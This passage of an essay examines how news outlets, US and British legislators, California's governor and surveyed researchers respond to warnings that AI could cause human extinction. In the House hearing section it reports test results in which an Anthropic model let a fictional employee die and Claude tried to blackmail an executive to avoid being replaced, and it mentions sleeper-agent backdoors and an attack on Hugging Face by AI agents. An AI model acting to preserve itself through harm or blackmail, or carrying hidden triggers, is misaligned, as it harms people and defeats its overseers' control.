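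Extinction gets less news coverage than most other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks covered by news outlets in 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Journalists may be dismissing the extinction warning by ignoring it, or they may have more to report about harms that have already happened.

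The sample is less global than the number of countries suggests. In a later version of the study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), American outlets published 7,983 of the articles, nearly two thirds of the total. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* published the most among American outlets, and the *Guardian* published 38% of the British articles. The results therefore depend heavily on what business journalists and one British newspaper choose to cover. This version also used a different list of risks, taken from the MIT Risk Repository, with no separate category for extinction.

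People who study or comment on the press disagree about whether journalists exaggerate the danger. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that they do. It cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of generative AI, and an analysis of early-2023 British coverage that found many sensational headlines. The communication scholar Nick Diakopoulos told Freethink that the public was getting a Hollywood version of the subject. But the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from several studies that AI coverage is generally positive and led by industry. A study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023 doesn't fully support either view. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more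 drama*, journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but uncertain about where AI was heading, and they often wrote as though its advance were inevitable.

The researchers disagree partly because they count different things at different times. A tally of alarming coverage would include the phrase "robot apocalypse", even though Mediaite used it in a story about people laughing. An article that mocks Yudkowsky and one that carefully explains his argument could both be counted as coverage of existential risk. To measure ridicule, a researcher would have to read the articles and record whether each one answers the warning, jokes about it or questions the speaker's motives.

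In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a Reuters Institute study of British AI coverage. His team linked nearly 60% of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. They also found that 33% of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. If journalists still favored industry sources in 2023, a professor warning of extinction had a harder time getting quoted than a chief executive. The CAIS statement may have made headlines partly because executives signed it.

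In her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova asked whose voices dominate British coverage of AI as an existential threat and whose are missing. She used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects power. This method can detect mockery that a word count would miss, but it relies on the researcher's judgement, and her title suggests she had little sympathy for the warning.

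### "Doomers" and the coverage of 2026

By 2026 some opponents of the warnings were treating them as harmful rather than funny, and calling the people who gave them "doomers". In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had blamed "doomers" and their inflammatory rhetoric after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home.

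The label "doomer" describes how pessimistic people are and leaves out what they know. A Turing Award winner and a volunteer with a printed cheat sheet can both be doomers, so the word hides the difference in expertise that credentials are meant to signal. "Industrial complex" adds an accusation about money. The *Inquirer* looked into funding and asked the philanthropies and donors concerned for comment, which is ordinary reporting. But Sacks and Lehane have interests of their own. Sacks had recently launched an AI super PAC (a fund for political spending), and Lehane works for a company that the warnings could hurt.

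The same *Inquirer* article mentioned Yudkowsky's work because a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, had published the book, which lays out their argument at length, in September 2025. Posting about a book is weak evidence that the book led to an attack. Even if it had, Lehane's complaint would be about the effects of saying that AI could kill everyone, and it would apply equally if the claim were true.

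Other coverage that year was more alarmed. AInauten, an AI news site, carried a report of an online panic that began when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Some researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and others much higher. The report presented these as the beliefs of the people building the technology, so its authority came from their position as insiders rather than from prizes or degrees. AInauten itself was sceptical but not dismissive. It welcomed the debate, but warned that the figures are gut estimates with no shared method, even though they look like measurements in a screenshot. It advised readers to ask for the reasoning behind each number. None of the reports on Doocy's exchange had tried to give Yudkowsky's reasoning.

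In March 2023 Doocy could only quote what one man expected to happen, but by September 2026 journalists could also report an actual event, the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton had also won a Nobel Prize in 2024. A newspaper that now takes his warning seriously might be responding to the prize, the attack, or three more years of experience with chatbots. Comparing its coverage of Hinton with an article about Yudkowsky from the same week would hold events constant, but the two men would still be making different claims. Hinton signed a statement describing extinction as a risk, while Yudkowsky's title says that everyone dies.

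## What legislators and officials have said on the record

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard a professor warn of human extinction, less than four months after people in the White House press room laughed at the idea of everyone on Earth dying. The hearing was titled *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*. Few people had stronger technical credentials than its three witnesses: Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

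### Experts before the Senate in 2023

Russell introduced himself in his *Written Testimony* as an AI researcher "with over 40 years of experience in the field". Within a page, he told senators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed humans in every relevant way, would present catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" if people built it with their current understanding. In a footnote, he complained that films such as *Terminator* lead people to fear that machines will become conscious. He wrote that the real problem is the machines' competence, just as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program.

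The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, also brought up science fiction. He said "the science-fiction image" of a device out of control held the public's attention, and that the written testimony in a way reinforced such nightmares. But he called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based", mentioned human extinction himself, and said the warnings came from "experts who know first hand the potential for harm".

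Blumenthal cited the witnesses' expertise to set their warning apart from fiction, but that doesn't mean their expertise had changed his mind. His subcommittee had held a similar hearing two months earlier, and he said in his opening remarks that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. A senator who already wants to regulate AI has good reason to invite eminent witnesses and mention their credentials. Those credentials may mainly have made it safer for him to say "extinction" in public.

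He was sometimes more alarmed than the experts. He told them that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away and that he thought they all agreed. Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell joked that humanity had responded as if an alien civilisation had emailed to announce its arrival and received an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal took up the comparison and called the email "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see". A volunteer who made the same joke in a staffer's office might have had the meeting cut short.

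Blumenthal was less receptive to a pause. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter in March, but he said, "I don't think it's gonna happen", arguing that the industry was in a gold rush. He preferred licences for high-risk development, independent testing, limits on certain uses and more transparency, several of which Bengio and Russell also supported. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked, "will Congress actually do anything?"

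Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, relied on experts in much the same way that October. In a speech shortly before his AI safety summit, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the CAIS statement on extinction and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. By citing experts, he could raise the possibility of extinction without giving his own estimate of how likely it was. The two House of Lords debates that followed ControlAI's campaign also put the subject on Parliament's record, but such debates don't commit ministers to act.

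### "Doomsday" on the Senate's agenda

Senators also cited experts' credentials to persuade one another. In June 2023, according to the Congressional Record (2023), one senator urged every colleague to attend a briefing by Antonio Torralba, a machine learning professor. The senator pointed out that Torralba led MIT's work on AI and said the briefing would be "pretty good stuff". Torralba's subject was what AI could and couldn't do at the time, and it is much easier to interest busy politicians in that than in extinction.

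That autumn the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues ran closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that the first session consisted only of powerful technology executives, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and that many people criticised it as a photo opportunity. She thought the later forums brought in more diverse and better-informed people.

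At a later forum on 6 December 2023, titled *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Bourgon submitted his prediction that extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI too soon. He asked for a new office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced AI chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe.

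The invitation shows that Senate leaders considered the subject respectable enough for an official agenda eight months after Jean-Pierre had thanked Doocy for the drama. It shows much less about what they believed. The statement Bourgon submitted is public, but the senators discussed it in private, and some may have come away thinking he was wildly wrong.

### *The Matrix* in a House hearing

On 25 June 2025, a legislator brought up films about killer robots as a warning during *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on why the United States must lead in AI. Advocates tend to worry that legislators will associate them with such films.

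Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, began with a stroke patient who could speak again thanks to AI. He then turned to a chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Next he played a scene from *The Matrix*, which he said showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said this nightmare scenario "should be a wake-up call for Congress". He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people.

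He went straight from the danger of machines that nobody controls to the danger of AGI in the hands of China, which he said would use it "to surveil and suppress us at every turn". These dangers are nearly opposites, since a government can't use a system to suppress anyone if it has lost control of it. Still, nobody in the transcript mocks the clip, and several members of both parties went on to ask about dangerous AI.

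Krishnamoorthi, the ranking member, showed the film before any witness had spoken, so testimony from scientists that morning can't explain his concern. The chairman introduced none of the three witnesses as a technical scientist. Thomas Mahnken was a defence strategist who ran a think tank. Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked on government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

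But technical people may have influenced him earlier. He displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and he mentioned a previous meeting with Clark. He also described an experiment Anthropic had just published, in which an AI model let a fictional employee die, which saved it from being replaced. Clark confirmed this but stressed that it was an extreme test scenario.

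Beall was the witness who appealed to other people's credentials. He told the committee that "Nobel laureates in physics and Turing Award winners in computer science" were warning that people might lose control of very advanced AI. The members who spoke after him brought up the experiments, and none mentioned the prizes. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, had read about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail the executive who was about to replace it. He asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it openly. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that people could put such a "sleeper agent" into an AI system, and that it was very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn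 replied. Clark's inside knowledge hadn't reassured him, though the second answer would have worried most people whoever gave it.

Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, told the witnesses that the hearing had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" and that anybody who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. But he concluded that the country had to win, and he asked about the location of data centres. Later he asked whether safety would slow the United States down. Clark said that it wouldn't, and compared safety research to the airbags and seat belts that help to sell cars. Johnson answered, "obviously you are an expert and I am not". He then asked Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" reduce speed.

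Fear of advanced AI can lead a legislator to want it built faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, accepted that superintelligence might be coming and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project, since the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. He believed a good part of the warning but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to the advocates' argument. She asked whether any state that lost control of its AI, including the United States, could give rise to an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

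*Washington is waking up to AGI*, a Transformer newsletter article from that week, praised the members for a level of awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". It also cited, as a reason for doubt, the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress was then considering. The moratorium was part of a budget bill, an earlier version of which had passed the House by a single vote.

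The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Unlike the hearing, this was a vote on AI policy, but it doesn't show that 99 senators were acting on the extinction warning. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat on the China committee, had cited what social media had done to children, especially young girls, when he argued against stripping states of their powers. A senator could also have voted to protect states' rights without having any opinion about superintelligence.

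### Asking a language model what Congress thinks

A few hearings involve a few dozen legislators at most. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic, aimed to cover every member of Congress. The project cost about $300 and used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk (here, risk to humanity as a whole) and how much they focused on competition with China.

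Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the analyst left them out of every chart. Some of them may consider the extinction warning absurd, some may never have thought about it, and others may be worried but see no benefit in saying so. Their public silence therefore can't be counted as dismissal without asking them.

Even legislators who talk about AI often turn to other subjects, such as China. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, summed up one Senate session as "America. Innovation. Race. Beat China." He was being sarcastic, but the scores also show that most members who spoke about AI had China in mind.

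The 21 members the post lists as taking AGI seriously are split almost evenly by party. By a count of the names, they are 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Their concerns differ more by party. Counting Sanders with the Democrats, the analyst credited 10 of those 11 with at least some concern about safety, but only 4 of the 10 Republicans, including one the post marks "maybe". Most of the other Republicans were concerned only about losing the race to China.

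Existential risk scores across Congress looked "mostly like noise", but most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. The analyst also thought that moderates might worry less than members at either extreme. A commenter pointed out that this could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates and few members who worry about existential risk. A chart would therefore show hardly any worried moderates even if moderates were as likely to worry as everyone else.

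In a section of the post headed "Those who know the technology fear it", the analyst noted that three of the members strongest on AI safety have some technical background. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. All three are Democrats.

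This is weak evidence for the heading. The analyst started with members who were already worried and then looked for technical training among them. To learn whether training makes a difference, the analyst would also have to count the technically trained members who aren't worried, and compare their share with the unworried share of lawyers or farmers. Beyer may also have enrolled because he was already concerned about AI. The analyst was impressed by Lieu's remark that "we are now entering the era of AI agents", which suggests the analyst may have mistaken fluency in the field's vocabulary for concern about its risks.

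The scores can also mislead, because the program averaged GPT-4o's possible answers according to how probable each one was. A member whose statements could equally well merit a 30 or a 90 would receive a 60, which fits neither reading. The analyst checked many of the quotes and some of the scores and found them reasonable, but didn't report having people score the same statements independently. Tokuda's place on the list is based on very few statements. Johnson isn't on the list, although he had expressed alarm at the China committee's hearing.

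Better scoring would not solve the biggest problem, which another commenter raised from experience in policy work. Politicians can say they are concerned about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw they can use as an excuse. The project could find members who use the language of AI risk, but it had no data on how they voted.

### Crane's question

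On 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives, academics and policy experts. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Min.

"I don't think it's going to kill us," said Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. His disagreement was fairly constructive. It also reversed the roles advocates expect, since a politician had raised the prospect of destruction and a technology expert played it down.

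It is unclear from the report what had prompted Crane. Many of his colleagues were anxious about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected customers because of its apparent ability to break into major institutions. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared instead that an AI system with moral scruples might stop American forces from killing people. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was enthusiastic, and called one company's automated factories "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen".

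Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, believed that AI could end in disaster but said he had no faith in Congress to adopt "common sense guardrails". He imagined the house being on fire ten years later. A scientist's reputation would not help much if the obstacle is Congress's failure to act.

### September 2026

By the autumn, legislators had a real incident to discuss, the attack on Hugging Face. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to IAPP. People with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that the senators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

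If these people were right, this is the best example in the public record of a messenger moving legislators towards action. Coxon had a technical credential from working at a leading laboratory, and giving up that job was evidence of sincerity. But the sources were anonymous, and in her own statement Klobuchar mentioned only "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". OpenAI was also urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation that same week, and the Hugging Face attack was recent, so nobody can say how much Coxon's departure contributed.

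Sanders had been citing scientists for some time. In December 2025 he said on CNN that the "science fiction fear of AI running the world" was not as outrageous as some had thought (The Washington Times, 2025). His reason was that some experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence soon. In Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026), he cites Hinton and Bengio and complains that Congress has done nothing since the 2023 pause letter. By September he was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

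Legislators quote business leaders as well as scientists. In a Senate floor speech published on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, a senator went through predictions about AI replacing workers by Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The senator described Musk as the wealthiest man on Earth, then said, "Maybe we should take him seriously." On this subject, people who intend to build and sell the technology may be more convincing than a professor.

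On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards a reporter asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also called the attack a "little Chernobyl".

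An article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, includes two politicians' reactions. Lieu said that an unbelievably crazy science-fiction scenario had actually happened, apparently referring to the attack, and that people must control AI and never the reverse. Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress.

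We can't tell from either reaction whether a Nobel laureate can change a sceptic's mind, because Sanders had organised the briefing and Lieu had signed the CAIS statement in 2023. The most useful witness would be a member who arrived thinking it was all nonsense, but no account from such a member has emerged. Lieu used "crazy" to describe the attack, which had already happened, as part of his case for doing something.

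Legislators who believed the warnings still faced ordinary political obstacles. NDTV Profit reported that substantive AI regulation remained stalled in the Senate and the House had left for the midterm elections. Foster and Lieu were leading a push for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power if Democrats won the chamber. According to IAPP, one difficulty was that Democrats on existing committees might not want to share their authority over AI.

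### The president's reply

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk also wanted more government oversight. On Monday, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

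AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. This accusation attacks motives and is harsher than anything Jean-Pierre said in 2023, when Yudkowsky's warning met with laughter at worst. Amodei and Altman were not spared the accusation, even though they run the world's leading AI companies.

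Trump also argued that the federal government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more restrictions could help China, Scripps News reported in *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Someone could oppose new rules for these reasons and still take the danger seriously. But the reasons don't address whether people might lose control of AI, which even a clever president couldn't prevent unless somebody knew how.

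On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His signature is poor evidence that he had come to believe the warning he had just called a conspiracy, because someone who feared only hackers could have signed as readily as someone who feared extinction.

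## When experts disagree or have something to gain

In August 2024, some of the world's best-known AI scientists gave California's politicians contradictory advice about SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties or large cyberattacks, take precautions, and keep the means to shut the models down. They could also have been liable if their models caused harm. The bill dealt with catastrophes in general, so people could support it without accepting the extinction warning, but some opponents treated it as a doomsday bill.

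### Li against Bengio

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", publicly opposed the bill on 6 August. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that it would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee. She also thought the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, models that anyone can download and build on, because people would hesitate to build on something its maker might turn off. Universities depend on such models. She was most alarmed that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She didn't discuss whether AI could cause mass casualties.

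The next day Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Some investors had said the bill was based on "science fiction scenarios". The professors replied, "as some of the experts who understand these systems most", that the risks were probable and significant enough to justify safety testing. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no problem being held accountable for them. That isn't quite right, because companies would have to pay for tests and lawyers even if the risks weren't real.

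On 15 August, Bengio (2024) replied directly to Li in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He professed "enormous respect" for her scientific work, then pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models still under their control. This exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. Marcus, the critic of language models who had signed the pause letter, told Li that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use of a model either. A legislator could settle both points by reading the bill, and technical credentials such as a Turing Award don't help with that.

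The scientists were mostly arguing about different things. The four professors said that the danger was real, and Li said that the bill would be expensive for universities and small developers. A legislator who trusted Li and Bengio equally could therefore learn from both, unlike in the earlier example, where two experts contradicted each other and Bayes' rule left the listener where she started. Both claims could be true, and then the legislator would have to decide how much expense the danger justified, which is a political question.

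Both scientists' articles had ties to outside interests. A note under Bengio's disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Lovely writes in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy* that neither *Fortune* nor the members of Congress who cited Li mentioned that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. She may well have opposed the bill for the reasons she gave, but readers weighing her credentials would have wanted to know about the start-up and its backer.

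### Whose experts

Other scientists were divided over SB 1047. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but that SB 1047 wasn't one of them. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, also opposed the bill, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said that its signatories had differing views of the risks but all wanted the bill to become law.

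The state's chamber of commerce publicised academics who agreed with it. CalChamber (2024) promoted Li's article and a statement from researchers, many of them students, at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". This is what Gieryn described as boundary-work. The researchers put forecasts of catastrophe outside science, and the four professors counted themselves among the people who understood AI best, although Lessig's field is law.

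Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar argument. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that they had relied heavily on their committee's staff, mainly "scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts". They also cited earlier testimony by Emily Bender, saying it had directly contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Neither letter mentioned Hinton or Bengio. The congresswomen could criticise the bill by citing other experts, without dismissing either Turing Award winner as crazy.

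Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill informed". According to Lovely, she described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", though nobody outside her office can say how much Li's standing influenced her. Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

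Politicians who hear experts disagree also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Lofgren wanted stronger evidence before the state imposed rules. Chuck Schumer had reached nearly the opposite conclusion after a Senate forum in October 2023, where some people said catastrophe was "not such a worry" and others said it was. "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk," he told reporters, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature on AI lobbying from around the turn of 2024. By that reasoning, politicians can act on a warning that many experts reject, as long as some credible people still give it.

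California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August in spite of Li, Lofgren and Pelosi.

### The veto and the new advisers

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. The bill also took no account of whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

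Newsom accepted the danger and gave reasons for rejecting the remedy, so it would be hard to call this a dismissal of the warning. His reasons are open to question. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, that is an argument for covering more models, and he could have asked Wiener for a broader bill. He also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Li had called the threshold arbitrary too, but her main complaint, the damage to open-source AI, doesn't appear in the message. Newsom mentioned experts but named none of the scientists on either side.

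On the same day, the governor announced who would help lead the analysis. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), from the California Governor's Office, described them as "the world's leading experts" on generative AI. They were Li, the "godmother of AI"; Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing; and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. Hinton, Bengio and Russell weren't on the list, although Russell teaches at Berkeley. The governor evidently valued credentials, but he could also choose which credentialed people to ask, and he included Li, the bill's best-known scientific opponent.

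### SB 53 and the laws of 2026

The advisers took the danger more seriously than Wiener's supporters might have expected. In their draft report, quoted by CalMatters, they wrote that without safeguards, powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". In the final version, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released in June, they recommended a "trust, but verify" policy but didn't endorse any particular bill.

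Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for SB 53. According to his office, the bill would protect employees who reveal serious risks, make large companies disclose their safety protocols, and require companies to report critical incidents, such as loss of control of a model, within 15 days. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. In the announcement by the California Governor's Office (2025), Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law moved the state towards the principles in their report.

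On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their liability. From 2029, anyone who sells audits covered by the law must register with the state. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened another group of experts. In the order he also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside AI companies and having the government verify a "kill switch", the feature Li had objected to in 2024.

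| Bill | What it asked for | Scientists' part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Testing, precautions and a means of shutdown for the largest models, with liability | Hinton, Bengio and Russell for; Li, Ng and Stoica against | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Drew on the report of Li's panel | Signed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Standards and registration for auditors, with audits optional for developers | Hinton, Bengio and Russell for SB 813 | Signed |

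Hinton, Bengio and colleagues including Russell and Lessig had called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". The same four professors had also backed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, so their support clearly wasn't enough to save a bill. It may have helped SB 813, which Newsom signed, but that law requires much less of AI companies, and AI agents had attacked Hugging Face by the time he signed it. SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, said that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems pose real threats to humanity, according to La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial*.

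The effect of industry lobbying is just as hard to separate from that of the scientists' testimony. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the possibility of SB 1047 passing set off an intense lobbying campaign. Both sides used scientists' names in the campaign. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance spoke for both researchers and business leaders. Isolating the scientists' effect would require comparing two similar bills that faced similar lobbying, and California has passed no such pair.

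The panel's influence is easier to trace. McNerney said that SB 813 put one of the panel's main recommendations into law, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. That fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, because the advisers did some of the legislators' work by giving them something they could turn into a bill, which a letter warning of catastrophe doesn't do.

### A divided profession

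What most AI researchers say about AI risk depends heavily on how the question is asked, so surveying them may not spare policymakers from choosing between famous experts who disagree.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A staffer who met one of these respondents could conclude either that the risks deserve concern or that they are overstated.

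Field found that answers tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two camps also differed in what they had read. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is one of the main reasons people like Bourgon and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to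 be dangerous.

Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. If so, a degree in machine learning doesn't reliably show that someone has considered the argument, whether they are a sceptic or a worried researcher who knows only the headlines. But the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

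The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the changes weren't statistically significant. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing by a small margin.

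Advocates can't conclude that an eminent author makes no difference. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field would probably have missed anything but a large effect. The texts also made different arguments, so the experiment couldn't have isolated the messenger's effect even with thousands of readers. It does suggest that spending a few minutes reading a Berkeley professor's argument rarely changes experts' minds.

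A much larger survey seems to show that hardly any researchers are worried about existential risk. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

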